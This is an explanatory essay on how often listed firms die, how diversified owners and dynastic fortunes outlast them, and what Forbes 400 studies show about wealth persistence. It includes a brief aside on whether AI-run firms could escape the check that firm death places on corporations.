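# Firm Mortality and the Persistence of Capital Owners

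## What ends when a firm dies, and who is left?

Firm mortality is the rate at which businesses stop existing as separate organizations, whether through bankruptcy, liquidation, merger or acquisition. Economists and sociologists have studied it for decades, mostly to learn why some firms last longer than others. The families, investment funds, foundations and endowments that put capital into a business may still hold that capital after the business has gone. When a big company disappears, its owners may therefore keep their economic power.

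### The firm in law

Most large firms are corporations. The law treats a corporation as an artificial person, which can own a factory, sign a contract, borrow money and go to court in its own name. It stays the same legal person even if all its members change. Stewart Kyd listed this "perpetual succession" among a corporation's features in the first treatise on English corporate law, published in the 1790s (quoted by the novelist Stross, 2018, in *Dude, you broke the future!*).

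Early corporations needed a special grant from the state, and the grant could expire. Capital Gains' *Corporate Mortality*, an issue of a finance newsletter, cites the East India companies, whose charters ran for a few decades until governments extended them. In 1844 the British Parliament let anyone register a company for a fee, and later laws limited what its shareholders could lose. As the corporation became a general-purpose form for private business, unlimited legal life became the default, although companies still die.

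Three groups have a stake in a firm. Shareholders own it, in the sense that they elect its board, receive any dividends and have a claim on whatever remains after the firm has paid its debts. Creditors have lent it money or supplied goods on credit. The firm owes them fixed sums and, if it closes, must pay them before the shareholders. Managers run the business from day to day and answer to the board. They are employees, though they often own some shares too.

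Limited liability means that shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares. If the company cannot pay its debts, its creditors cannot take a shareholder's house unless that shareholder personally guaranteed a loan, as banks often ask founders of small firms to do.

### An invented firm

Suppose a company called Tarn Pumps makes pumps for water utilities. It has 10 million shares trading at $20, so its shares are worth $200 million in total. The founder holds 3 million shares, the managers hold 200,000 between them, a large investment fund holds 500,000, and thousands of small investors hold the other 6.3 million. Tarn also owes $100 million. Of this, $60 million is a bank loan secured on the factory and $40 million is unsecured debt to suppliers and bondholders.

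The word "owner" can be ambiguous, as the fund illustrates. The money in it belongs to savers, such as a nurse with a retirement account, who gains if Tarn's shares rise and loses if they fall. The nurse is a beneficial owner, meaning the person for whose benefit someone else holds an asset. The company that runs the fund is an asset manager, which picks the investments, usually casts the votes that come with the shares, and takes a fee. Neither of them decides what Tarn does. The founder has 30 percent of the votes, and most of the others are scattered among small investors, so she can normally choose the board. This makes her the controller, even though she owns less than a third of the company.

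The fund is also a diversified owner, meaning its capital is spread so widely that no single failure matters much. It holds $100 billion of assets, and its stake in Tarn is one ten-thousandth of that. Its other holdings include 5 percent of Corbel Industries, a bigger pump maker with 45 million shares trading at $52.

Now let Tarn end in three different ways, leaving out taxes and fees.

In the first, a cheaper rival takes its customers and Tarn cannot pay its debts. A court appoints a trustee, who sells the factory, patents and stock for $80 million and pays claims in order of legal priority. The bank is paid first. The unsecured creditors share the remaining $20 million, which gives them fifty cents for each dollar they are owed, and the shareholders get nothing.

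In the second case, Tarn is healthy and Corbel buys all its shares at $26 each in cash, for a total of $260 million. A subsidiary may keep the Tarn name, but Tarn no longer exists as a separate business.

In the third case, Corbel pays with its own shares. It issues one new share for every two Tarn shares, 5 million in total, and afterwards has 50 million shares.

| | Bankruptcy and liquidation | Cash takeover | Share-swap merger |
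|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | Nothing from Tarn; keeps her other savings | $78 million in cash | 1.5 million Corbel shares (3 percent), worth $78 million |
| Diversified fund | Nothing from Tarn; keeps 99.99 percent of its assets | $13 million in cash, plus its old 5 percent of Corbel | 5 percent of the larger Corbel |
| Managers | No jobs; worthless shares | $5.2 million in cash; some lose their jobs | Corbel shares worth $5.2 million; some lose their jobs |
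| Creditors | Bank: $60 million, in full. Others: $20 million of their $40 million | A claim for the full $100 million on a Corbel subsidiary | A claim for the full $100 million on a Corbel subsidiary |
| Factory and staff | Buyers have the machines; the team has scattered | Corbel has both | Corbel has both |

Only the bankruptcy really hurts the founder. She loses a stake once worth $60 million, though limited liability protects any money she had already taken out and invested elsewhere. After either sale, she is richer than before and no longer runs a pump company.

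The fund's position barely changes in any column. It loses $10 million in the bankruptcy, far less than its value moves on an ordinary day. In the cash takeover, it receives $13 million for its Tarn shares, but as the owner of 5 percent of Corbel it also indirectly bears $13 million of the price. It still owns 5 percent of Tarn's factory, now through Corbel. In the share swap, its 5 percent stakes in the two pump makers become a 5 percent stake in the combined company.

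A firm can also survive bankruptcy while its owners lose it. In a reorganization, creditors may exchange their claims for new shares, and the old shareholders lose their entire stake while the company keeps operating. So firm death and the loss of a fortune can each happen without the other.

### How long listed firms last

Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, measured how common such endings are. They used Compustat, a commercial database of company accounts, to study more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies from 1950 to 2009. They treated the first year a company reported sales in the database as its birth and the year it stopped as its death.

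Their main finding is that the death rate hardly depends on age. A company that has been on the market for forty years is about as likely to vanish next year as one that has been there for ten. Radioactive atoms decay by the same rule. If N(0) companies start together and a constant fraction λ of the survivors dies each year, the number left after t years is

N(t) = N(0) × e^(−λt)

and half have gone after ln 2 / λ years, the half-life. Daepp and colleagues put the typical half-life at about ten years, which means that roughly 7 percent of the surviving companies die each year. Of a thousand companies, about 500 would remain after ten years, 250 after twenty and 30 after fifty.

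Estimates of company half-life run from 7 to 12 years, depending on how they treat companies that were still alive when the data ended. The lowest estimate uses only companies that were both born and died within the period, which excludes the long-lived ones. Methods that include survivors give 10.5 to 12 years. The early records are also flawed, since they show almost no company deaths before 1970, but repeating the analysis on 1975 to 2009 alone changed the half-lives by less than two years.

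The line of business also made little difference to how long a company lasted. "It doesn't matter if you're selling bananas, airplanes, or whatever," Hamilton told the Santa Fe Institute, where the team worked. Companies that were larger at birth did tend to last somewhat longer.

The constant mortality rate seems less reliable for very old companies. Daepp and colleagues calculated that if a rate of about 10 percent a year held everywhere, none of a hundred million companies should reach the age of 200, yet several in Japan and Europe have. The rule is best read as a description of a company's first few decades on the stock market, and we can learn little from it about corner shops or family workshops that never listed.

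The study's definition of death matters more here than the exact half-life. Mergers and acquisitions make up 45.1 percent of the deaths, bankruptcy 4.5 percent and liquidation 3.5 percent. The study also counts a company as dead if it went private, so that its shares no longer traded, even if it kept operating as before. On these figures, a listed company is more than five times as likely to end like Tarn in the second or third column of the table as in the first. That ratio could be too high, because another 43 percent of deaths are classed as "other" or "unlisted", and some of those companies may have failed quietly. Confirmed failures are 8 percent of deaths, and the share would rise to about half if every unclear case were also a failure.

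Stross gives a more dramatic figure, saying that the typical lifespan of a company in the S&P 500 index of large American firms has fallen from 60 years in the 1950s to less than 20 today. But such figures usually measure time spent in the index, and a company can drop out just by shrinking.

It can be hard to tell whether even a single firm has died. Kongō Gumi, a Japanese builder founded in 578, was reputedly the oldest company in the world. Daepp and colleagues report that it went into liquidation in 2006, when the Takamatsu Corporation bought its assets, but Capital Gains describes it as a going concern today. The independent company ended and its building work continued under a new owner, so whether the firm died depends on whether "firm" means the independent company or the building work.

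### Three kinds of economic power

"Economic power" can mean at least three things, and not all of them end when a firm does.

An owner's share of wealth is their wealth divided by the total wealth of the economy. The share matters because it can fall even while the owner's fortune grows. If Tarn's founder earns 3 percent a year on her $78 million while the economy's total wealth grows by 5 percent, her share shrinks.

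Another is control over firms' decisions, the ability to decide what a company makes, whom it hires, what it charges and whether it sells itself. The founder had this at Tarn with 30 percent of the shares. Her wealth went up in both the cash takeover and the share swap, but the takeover left her with no control, and the swap left her with 3 percent of the votes in a much larger company, which will not usually give her much influence.

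The last is operating capacity, meaning the staff, machines and know-how that produce the pumps. An owner can be very wealthy and have none of it. Sources disagree about how well operating capacity survives the end of a firm. Capital Gains calls the corporation "a wrapper on assets and human capital" that will carry on without it, and traces the management habits of today's big technology companies back to Intel in the 1970s, and from there to Fairchild Semiconductor, where Intel's team had worked. Gwern Branwen, in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, is more pessimistic. He argues that companies consist of people and that nobody can copy a company the way a bacterium copies itself; a division that a successful firm spins off may have none of what made the parent good. Ideas such as paying staff in shares probably spread easily between firms, while the working habits of a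 particular team do not. If so, bankruptcy destroys more operating capacity than the sale price of the machines suggests, and a takeover that keeps the team together destroys less.

### The question

If owners outlast their firms, lasting power may belong to the owners. Joseph Schumpeter's idea of creative destruction, in which new firms keep ruining old ones, is reassuring about power only if the firms held it. Sherman Fairchild, who founded Fairchild Semiconductor, was also the largest individual shareholder in IBM, because his father had helped to found it. Someone in that position can lose a company and still have the means to back the next one, and an owner with a small stake in every company is barely affected by which ones fail. But owners don't always keep their wealth when a firm fails. Tarn's founder lost most of what she had in the bankruptcy, and owners also face problems that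 companies do not, such as passing their wealth on to heirs.

The question matters for AI because people who compare corporations with superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human) often cite firm death as a check on corporations. Branwen, for example, treats bankruptcy as a slow outside test that constrains what a company's planners believe. An organization run by AI might escape part of that check. *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, argues that such a firm could copy its best workers and its whole culture exactly, which human firms cannot do. But if owners held the power all along, firm death was a weaker check than the comparison assumes, and the AI systems that most need watching may be those that hold shares.

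## How can an owner outlast the firms it owns?

An owner can outlast its firms by spreading its money over many of them and, when others buy some of those firms, reinvesting the proceeds in new ones. When Tarn Pumps went bankrupt, the diversified fund lost one ten-thousandth of its assets. Any large owner can absorb one such failure, but over fifty years its capital must survive the disappearance of nearly every firm it now holds.

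### A thousand firms over fifty years

Suppose an owner puts $1 million into each of 1,000 listed firms. To isolate the effect of firm death, we leave out growth, dividends and taxes, so a stake in a living firm stays worth $1 million. With a half-life of ten years, about 67 of the firms die in the first year. We assume that a tenth of deaths wipe out the shareholders, which is close to the 8 percent of deaths that Daepp and colleagues could confirm as bankruptcies or liquidations. We also assume that the rest, mostly takeovers, pay fair value.

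About seven stakes then go to zero, and limited liability caps the loss at $7 million. The other 60 firms pay out $60 million, which the owner uses to buy stakes in 60 new firms. It ends the year with $993 million in 993 firms. Its yearly loss to firm death is the death rate times the fraction of deaths that wipe out shareholders, or 7% × 0.1 = 0.7%.

| Years | Original firms left | Newcomers held | Value of all stakes |
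|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | $1,000 million |
| 10 | 500 | 433 | $933 million |
| 20 | 250 | 621 | $871 million |
| 50 | 31 | 676 | $707 million |

After fifty years, only 1 in 32 of the original firms is left, but the owner still has 71 percent of its money. About five years of growth at 7 percent would make up the loss. The owner keeps this much largely because it reinvests its payouts. If it spent each payout as it came, it would have $31 million left.

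Spreading money across firms doesn't change an owner's average loss, but it nearly removes the chance of ruin. An owner that keeps its whole $1 billion in one firm at a time, and moves to another whenever a buyer pays it out, faces the same odds as one that spreads its money. Its average loss over fifty years is therefore also 29 percent, but it has a 29 percent chance of losing everything and otherwise loses nothing.

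A tenth may be too low a fraction. Bessembinder (2018), in *Do Stocks Outperform Treasury Bills?*, followed almost 26,000 common stocks on the main US exchanges from 1926 to 2016. Mergers, share exchanges and liquidations removed 12,560 of them from the market, and the median stock in this group had returned 103 percent over its listed life. The exchanges delisted another 9,187, often because the share price or the firm's capital had fallen too low, and the median stock in that group had lost 92 percent. Mauboussin and Callahan (2023), in *Birth, Death, and Wealth Creation*, found a similar split for 1976 to 2022. Mergers accounted for 58 percent of departures, and bankruptcy or a breach of exchange rules accounted for 39 percent.

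If each of the 9,187 removals counted as a total loss, the owner in the example would lose 2.9 percent a year instead of 0.7. That rate is probably too high for an owner that holds firms in proportion to their market value, since the firms that exchanges remove tend to be small. An owner that earns the return on the whole market should not subtract this loss again, because Bessembinder's return figures already include what shareholders lost on stocks that left the market.

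### A few firms earn almost everything

The example also overstates how well surviving firms do, since it assumes that every one keeps its value. In Bessembinder's data, only 42.6 percent of stocks returned more while listed than one-month Treasury bills, which are nearly risk-free loans to the US government. The most common result, rounded to the nearest 5 percent, was a loss of 100 percent. Yet the market as a whole did far better than Treasury bills.

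Compounding explains how both can be true. A shareholder can lose at most 100 percent but can gain any amount, and this asymmetry grows over time. Bessembinder gives a simple example of a stock that is equally likely to rise or fall by 20 percent each period. After two periods, it has gained 44 percent with probability one quarter, lost 4 percent with probability one half, or lost 36 percent with probability one quarter. The average return is zero, but the shareholder loses money three times out of four.

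The results are even more lopsided in dollars. Bessembinder defines wealth creation as what shareholders gained beyond what the same money would have earned in Treasury bills. By that measure, about 25,300 companies together created nearly $35 trillion up to 2016. The top 1,092, just over 4 percent of them, accounted for all of it, and the top 90 accounted for more than half.

*One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets* (Bessembinder, 2026), the latest update, covers 29,081 firms through the end of 2025. By then, net wealth creation had grown to $91 trillion. The top 1,082 firms, or 3.7 percent, accounted for all of it, and 46 firms accounted for half. About 59 percent of firms left their shareholders worse off than Treasury bills would have. More than half of the century's total came between 2017 and 2025, and 13 firms accounted for half of that.

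Although 4 percent of firms account for all the net wealth created, many of the others also created wealth. In the 2026 figures, 17,197 firms lost a combined $10.7 trillion and another 10,802 gained the same amount, so the gains of the top 1,082 equal the net total. Dollar figures favor firms that were already big. As Mauboussin and Callahan point out, a company worth $3 trillion creates a hundred times as much wealth as one worth $30 billion when both beat the market by the same percentage.

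Investors who cannot pick the few winners in advance can still be certain of owning them by owning every firm. Bessembinder simulated an investor who holds one randomly chosen stock each month for ninety years. This investor did worse than the whole market in 96 percent of the runs, and worse than Treasury bills in 73 percent.

The owner also has to keep buying. Apple, Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon created 21 percent of the century's net wealth, and none of them was on the market before 1980. A family that bought every American stock in 1926 and never added a new one would have missed all five. An index fund adds new companies automatically, because it holds all the stocks on a published list and follows the list as it changes, but it can buy them only after they go public. Mauboussin and Callahan estimate that Amazon created nearly all of its wealth after going public, whereas Meta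 created a fifth of its wealth before.

### The arithmetic of a wealth share

Keeping up with the market is not enough to keep a place in the economy, because an owner also spends, pays taxes and pays people to manage its money. Its share of total wealth changes each year at roughly this rate:

growth of share = return − spending − taxes − fees − growth of total wealth

An owner's wealth grows at its rate of return minus spending, taxes and fees, each expressed as a percentage of that wealth. Each heir's share grows at that rate minus the growth rate of the number of heirs.

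The calculations below use a return of 7 percent after inflation, which is about what US stocks have earned over the past century. *The last century was great for US stocks* (Morrow 2026) quotes Bessembinder's figures of 10.1 percent a year, with inflation of roughly 3 percent. The other numbers below are illustrative. The time a share takes to halve or double is ln 2 divided by its growth rate.

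| Percent a year | Family spends 3% | Family spends 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Return | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Spending | −3.0 | −1.0 |
| Taxes | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Fees | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Growth of total wealth | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| **Family's share** | **−0.5 (halves in 139 years)** | **+1.5 (doubles in 46 years)** |
| Growth in number of heirs | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| **Each heir's share** | **−2.5 (halves in 28 years)** | **−0.5 (halves in 139 years)** |

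The fortune of the family that spends 3 percent still grows by 2 percent a year, and after 139 years it is sixteen times as large. Total wealth is by then thirty-two times as large, so the family's share has halved. There are also sixteen times as many heirs, so each has as much money as the founder had, but only one thirty-second of the founder's share of total wealth.

If the family cuts its spending to 1 percent, its share of total wealth grows instead of shrinking. The share would grow at any spending rate below 2.5 percent. Each heir's share still shrinks, so only the family as a whole gains, and it matters a lot whether the heirs keep the fortune together or divide it. An endowment has no heirs, so only the family line of the table applies to it. No share can grow at 1.5 percent forever, because once an owner holds a large part of total wealth, its own growth raises the growth rate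 of the total.

The growth of total wealth depends on everyone's saving and returns, so the equation compares one owner with all the others. Economist Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* describes an economy in which nearly all income comes from capital. If everyone there paid the same tax rate, saved at the same rate, earned the same return and suffered no shocks, inequality would eventually stabilize. If some people persistently saved more than others, the gap between them and everyone else would keep widening. Today people also save out of wages, which adds to total wealth without adding to any old fortune. The owner of an old fortune that earns an average return must therefore spend a smaller fraction of it than the average owner does to keep the same share of total wealth.

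### Which investors end up holding the market?

The equation takes the return as given, but an owner chooses which risks to take, and some risks with a good average return are ruinous when taken repeatedly. In 1956, John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out how much a gambler should stake on each of a series of favorable bets.

Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time and a bet on heads pays even money. A gambler who stakes everything on each toss gains 20 percent per toss on average and is broke after the first tails. Staking half looks prudent, and still gains 10 percent per toss on average. But heads multiplies the gambler's money by 1.5 and tails by 0.5, so the long-run growth rate is

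0.6 × ln 1.5 + 0.4 × ln 0.5 = −0.034

and the money shrinks by about 3 percent per toss. Staking a fifth gives

0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 = +0.020

or growth of 2 percent per toss, and no other fixed fraction does better. The Kelly rule is to choose the stake that maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, which is the same as maximizing its long-run growth rate.

Unlike a casino's fixed odds, the odds in a market are prices, which depend on what other investors do. In 1992, the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley asked which investing rules win when investors in effect bet against one another. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) summarizes the answer. In their model, each asset pays out in only one possible state of the world, for example a dollar if there is a drought. A Kelly investor divides its savings among these assets in proportion to how likely it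 thinks each state is. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, a later paper in the same line of work, calls this betting one's beliefs. If only one investor does this with correct probabilities, and it saves at least as large a fraction of its wealth as anyone else, it eventually owns everything. A rational investor with correct beliefs and a sensible attitude to risk can still choose a portfolio that grows too slowly, and lose out to less rational investors.

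An example adapted from Blume and Easley's *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008) shows how wealth moves between investors. Two investors each hold half of all wealth. The informed investor knows that state A has a 60 percent chance of occurring, while the mistaken one thinks the chance is 50 percent. The price of a claim that pays a dollar in state A is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth, so it starts at 55 cents. If A occurs, the informed investor's share of wealth rises to 54.5 percent, and if it doesn't, the share falls to 44.4 percent. On average, the ratio of the informed investor's wealth to the mistaken one's grows by about 2 percent a round. After a hundred rounds, or a century if each round is a year, the informed investor will typically have about 88 percent of the wealth.

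In their 2006 paper, *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley replaced fixed investing rules with people who plan their consumption over an endless future. They found that only patience and beliefs decide who survives, and that attitudes to risk drop out. They give each investor a survival index,

s = ln β − I

where β is the weight the investor puts on the next period compared with this one, and I measures how far its beliefs are from the truth, with zero for correct beliefs. Anyone whose index is below the highest in the market ends up with nothing.

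In the example with two investors, β is the fraction of wealth that an investor saves each round, and the mistaken investor's I is 0.020. If the mistaken investor saves 98 percent and the informed one saves 95 percent, their indices are −0.040 and −0.051, so the mistaken investor ends up with the whole market. Saving more can therefore make up for mistaken beliefs, up to a point. Cutting the family's spending from 3 percent to 1 percent works the same way.

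An owner with no special knowledge can hold every asset in proportion to its market value, which means accepting the forecast implied by market prices. In the model, such an owner earns exactly the average return, so its share of wealth changes only if it saves more or less than the others. Better forecasters gain at the expense of worse ones, which doesn't affect this owner's share.

These results depend on assumptions that no real economy meets. Markets must be complete, meaning investors can trade on every possible outcome. When markets are incomplete, optimists can push prices so high that well-informed investors sensibly consume more and save less, and their low saving eventually drives them out. Total output must also stay within bounds. In an economy that keeps growing, as most have for two centuries, the shape of people's preferences also matters, and an investor with the lower index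 can end up with everything. In the 2020 model in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality*, new people enter the economy, and their arrival alone makes market selection fail.

Blume and Easley's main results also assume that investors live forever, which fits a foundation or a long-lasting trust better than a person. The theorems give a reason to expect wealth to drift toward patient owners with accurate beliefs, but they are a poor basis for predicting that any one owner will end up with all the wealth.

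### Shocks that hit everything at once

Spreading capital protects an owner from trouble that strikes firms separately. Suppose that n stocks all have the same volatility σ, meaning the standard deviation of their monthly returns, and that each pair has correlation ρ. An owner that splits its money equally among them has a portfolio volatility of

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

As n grows, the second term under the root approaches zero, leaving only the first. In Bessembinder's data, the monthly returns of individual stocks have a standard deviation of 18.1 percent. With an assumed correlation of 0.1, a portfolio of a hundred stocks has a volatility of 6.0 percent, and one of infinitely many would still have 5.7 percent. The actual volatility of the whole US market, weighted by value, is 5.4 percent. An owner of all US stocks cannot reduce that volatility by buying more US stocks.

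The portfolio of a thousand firms has the same weakness, because its assumptions can fail together. Mauboussin and Callahan note that bankruptcies rise in recessions and that takeovers are rarer when markets do badly. More than a tenth of deaths will then wipe out the shareholders, and fewer buyers will pay for the rest. They also note that whole-market returns skew toward large losses, although individual stock returns skew toward large gains.

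The market "could drop 50% in less than a year," Bessembinder says in Morrow (2026), *46 firms accounted for half the wealth generated by the stock market*. If every fortune halves, each owner's share of the total stays the same. The owners whose share shrinks are those with debts or fixed commitments. An owner that has borrowed $500 million to hold $1 billion of shares has nothing left after such a fall. A debt-free owner with $1 billion that has promised its heirs $30 million a year is then spending 6 percent of its wealth annually instead of 3. Wars and expropriation can do more lasting damage, because they can take everything some owners hold in a country while others keep what they have.

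## Do family fortunes outlast the firms that made them?

A family that earns an ordinary return and spends modestly can in principle keep its share of total wealth for generations. It is hard to tell whether real families do, because private owners rarely have to publish what they own. Much of what economists know about the largest American fortunes comes from *Forbes* magazine, which has estimated the wealth of the 400 richest Americans every year since 1982, using shareholdings, court records, press stories and interviews. Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from its list.

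### Who stayed on the Forbes 400

In *The Myth of Dynastic Wealth* (2015), the investment professionals Arnott, Bernstein and Wu argue that great fortunes fade quickly, responding to the economist Thomas Piketty's warning that inherited wealth would grow faster than the economy. They sorted the people on the 1982 list into 297 families and looked for them on later lists. By 2014, only 34 of the original people remained. Many had died, since their average age in 1982 was 62, so the researchers also counted relatives with the same surname. Counting relatives, 69 of the 297 families still had a member on the 2014 list, and together they held 39 percent of its wealth.

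They then compared the families with a portfolio of 60 percent US shares and 40 percent bonds whose owner paid no tax and spent nothing. That portfolio would have grown 28-fold between 1982 and 2014, while the wealth of the 69 surviving families grew 13-fold. The authors could not see what happened to a family after it left the list, so they gave it the average return of that year's losers and excluded it from later years. On that assumption, the average family's wealth grew about 6-fold, or 5.9 percent a year.

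Arnott and colleagues attribute the decline of family fortunes to ten drains, including taxes, fees, charity, lawsuits, bad investments and division among heirs. They calculate that if each cost 1 percent a year, a 5 percent return would become a 5 percent loss and the fortune would halve every 14 years. The ten costs are illustrative, and some overlap. They also concede that a family with a billion dollars would find it much harder to waste its fortune than one with twenty million.

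The tax-free portfolio is a harsh yardstick because families have to spend some of their wealth, and both shares and bonds did exceptionally well in those years. The families' share of total wealth is a fairer test. According to Zheng (2019), in *Wealth Shares in the Long Run*, total American household wealth grew by 5.7 percent a year from 1986 to 2018. The periods differ slightly, but the average family in Arnott and colleagues' estimate seems to have roughly kept pace with that growth. Arnott and colleagues call the portfolio's return "real", although its 28-fold gain matches market returns before inflation. If their family figures are adjusted for inflation, the families did even better.

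Family fortunes on older lists fared worse. Arnott and colleagues also followed the ten richest families of 1918, 1930, 1957 and 1968. Relative to US output per person, these fortunes halved every 8 to 13 years until they could no longer be traced. By 1930, five of the ten richest families of 1918 had fallen out of the top thirty.

Part of that decline comes from the method. A list of the ten richest families includes many at their peak, so most will slip afterward even if they manage their money well. When a family fell off one of the early lists, the authors had to guess its wealth, and assumed it was half of what the family would have needed to stay on. The period was also harder for the rich, with the Depression, a world war and steep taxes on large estates. Of the ten richest families of 1982, eight were still on the list in 2014 and six were still in the top ten.

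### Heirs and founders

High turnover on the Forbes 400 doesn't show whose fortunes disappear. In *The enduring importance of family wealth*, Korom, Lutter and Beckert (2017) studied all 1,488 people who appeared on the list between 1982 and 2013. They counted as self-made only people who had built their fortunes more or less from scratch, so Donald Trump, who expanded his father's property company, counts as an heir. They then estimated people's risk of dropping off the list using survival analysis, which medical researchers use to estimate how a patient's risk of dying depends on age or treatment.

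Heirs fell from 58 percent of the list in 1982 to 33 percent in 2013 because most newcomers were founders. But an heir's risk of dropping off the list was about 39 percent lower than that of a self-made person of similar age and wealth. Having relatives on the list reduced the risk further, up to about ten relatives.

Heirs slipped down the ranking by about three places a year relative to the self-made. Founders were more likely than heirs both to climb the ranking and to drop off it. Differences in diversification could produce this pattern, since a founder often has nearly everything in one firm, which may multiply in value or collapse. Korom and colleagues attribute the durability of inherited fortunes to family control of corporations and expert financial advice. That is plausible, but their statistical model includes neither factor, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

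A person who dies leaves the Forbes 400, even if the fortune passes intact to a spouse. In *Rising Inequality and Declining Mobility in the Forbes 400*, Fernholz and Hagler (2024) therefore linked parents, spouses and children into dynasties from 1985 to 2020. For example, they treat the wealth of Steve Jobs, who died in 2011, and his widow, Laurene Powell Jobs, who joined the list in 2012, as one continuous fortune. They divided each dynasty's wealth by its number of listed members and ranked the top 200.

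The ranking of dynasties has become more rigid. The correlation between a dynasty's rank in one year and its rank five years later rose from about 0.55 in the late 1980s to more than 0.7 after 2010. (A correlation of 1 would mean the order never changed.) Fewer new families entered the top 50 or the top 100. The top 50 dynasties also raised their share of the wealth in the data set from about 35 percent to almost 55 percent.

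Five years is much shorter than a generation, so these figures are weak evidence about whether grandchildren will still be rich. Fernholz and Hagler also note that *Forbes* may have become better at finding rich people. If its early lists missed people whom later ones added, the early years would look more turbulent than they were.

### New money or old money?

Between 1986 and 2018, the Forbes 400's share of American household wealth rose from 0.9 percent to 2.8 percent. The share could have risen because the people on the list grew richer faster than everyone else, or because newcomers with bigger fortunes replaced them. For example, suppose the richest person in a country has $10 billion, and the next year someone else overtakes her with $12 billion. The wealth of "the richest person" has risen by 20 percent, although she is no richer.

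Gomez (2023), in *Decomposing the Growth of Top Wealth Shares*, attributes growth in a top group's share of wealth to three sources. The wealth of existing members may grow faster than the economy, people whose fortunes have risen may displace those whose fortunes have lagged, and deaths and population growth account for the rest. On the Forbes 400, displacement accounts for about half of the recent rise. In an earlier version, *Displacement and the Rise in Top Wealth Inequality* (2016, revised 2019), Gomez estimates that since 1983 existing members had added 1.9 percent a year to the list's share and displacement had added 2.3 percent.

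The earlier version also gives a simple formula for displacement:

displacement per year = ½ × (ζ − 1) × ν²

Here ν is the volatility of individual fortunes (how widely their yearly growth rates differ), and ζ describes the gaps between fortunes. The closer ζ is to 1, the wider the gaps among the richest people and the harder it is to overtake them. With ν at 27 percent and ζ at 1.5, the formula gives 1.8 percent a year, not far from the measured 2.3 percent.

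By Gomez's measure, displacement fell from 3.2 percent a year in the 1980s to 1.5 percent in the 2010s. About half of the fall came from steadier fortunes and half from wider gaps between them. The richest American had about 10 times as much wealth as the median member of the Forbes 400 in 1983 and about 50 times as much in 2023, according to *The Great Gatsby Curve Among America's Über Rich* (2023).

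Zheng finds a much larger role for new money over long periods. Entry explains about half of the rise in the list's share since 2006, but more than 80 percent of the rise since 1986. The results differ mostly because of who counts as new. Suppose a founder joins the list in 1996 with $1 billion and has $100 billion by 2018. Gomez works year by year, so nearly all of that growth counts as an existing member getting richer. Zheng follows the people who were on the list at the start of the period, so the founder's entire fortune counts as new money if the period starts in 1986 but as old money if it starts in 2006.

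To follow a fixed group, Zheng had to trace people who had left the list, using other wealth estimates and property records. The early members' wealth grew by 6.3 percent a year, slightly faster than national wealth, which grew by 5.7 percent. Without newcomers, the list's share of national wealth would have risen from 0.9 percent to only 1.1 percent.

The studies agree more than their titles suggest once we separate the questions they ask.

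| What happened to the early lists? | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| How many people from 1982 were still listed in 2014? | 34 of 400 | Arnott and colleagues |
| How many families from 1982 still had a member listed in 2014? | 69 of 297 | Arnott and colleagues |
| How much of the list's wealth did those families hold in 2014? | 39 percent | Arnott and colleagues |
| How much did the 1982 members hold in 2018, compared with the whole 2018 list? | $1 trillion, against $3 trillion | Zheng |
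| What happened to the 1986 members' share of all US wealth by 2018? | It rose from 0.9 to 1.1 percent | Zheng |

The early members' share of the list's wealth had fallen to a third as newcomers overtook them, but they still held as much of the country's wealth as before. The whole list held 2.8 percent of national wealth, so their third came to about 0.9 percent, which is what the entire list held in 1986.

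The 400 families on the 1982 list lost no ground as a group, but the typical family did not do as well, and none was guaranteed to keep its place. Zheng's growth rates give more weight to larger fortunes, so a few enormous successes can make up for many families that fell behind. Bessembinder found the same pattern among individual stocks.

### Leaving the list while staying rich

It took $75 million to get onto the first Forbes 400. The September 2026 list required $4.4 billion, according to CultureMap Houston's *Houston oil tycoon is city's richest billionaire for 2026, Forbes finds* (2026). A family that barely made the first list would have needed to grow its money by 9.7 percent a year for 44 years, after taxes and spending, to make the latest one. At 5.7 percent a year, it would have kept pace with the country but would now have about $860 million, a fifth of what it needed.

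The Emirati newspaper *Emarat Al Youm* (2026) reported that a record 590 American billionaires, including Oprah Winfrey and Taylor Swift, were not rich enough to make the 2026 list. Studies that treat leaving the list as the end of a fortune would count any former members in this group as failures, even though they are still billionaires.

A fortune can also disappear from rankings of individuals when it passes to many heirs. Arnott and colleagues count 25 du Ponts on the 1982 list and none after 1998. But the du Ponts were on *Forbes*' 2014 list of families, and their 3,500 members made them the largest family on it, according to CultureMap Dallas' *Richest families in Texas*. Families needed a combined fortune of at least $1 billion to qualify. Arnott and colleagues found a single Rockefeller in 2014, worth about $3 billion, while *America's Decabillionaire Families* (Chang, Chung and colleagues,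 2024) puts the whole family's wealth above $10 billion.

Counting surnames misses heirs with other names. Arnott and colleagues tell of a Vanderbilt family reunion in 1973 at which none of the 120 descendants was a millionaire. Korom and colleagues mention another branch, the Burdens, whom a search for Vanderbilts would have missed. Their family office (a private company that invests for a single family) has managed part of the old railroad fortune since 1949 and was still increasing it six generations after Cornelius Vanderbilt.

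Some kinds of wealth are also much easier to see than others. A reporter can value a founder's stake in a listed company in minutes, but not an heir's interests in a dozen trusts and partnerships. Quartz reports that Bloomberg's ranking of the world's richest families leaves out some whose wealth is "too diffuse or opaque to be valued." When US tax researchers compared the *Forbes* lists with estate tax returns, they found 26 people who had died rich enough for the list without ever appearing on it. But the estates of people who had been on the list were worth, on average, about half of what *Forbes* had estimated, perhaps because it missed debts or counted a couple's joint assets as one person's.

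A family may still control wealth it has given away. If a founder gives shares to a family foundation, the foundation may keep and vote them for decades, with relatives on its board. The heirs are poorer, but the block of capital still exists. Arnott and colleagues treat charitable giving as wealth that returns to society, which is true of a gift that buys vaccines but less clearly true of shares held this way. Dynasty trusts, which hold wealth for many generations, also make it hard to say how much any one heir owns.

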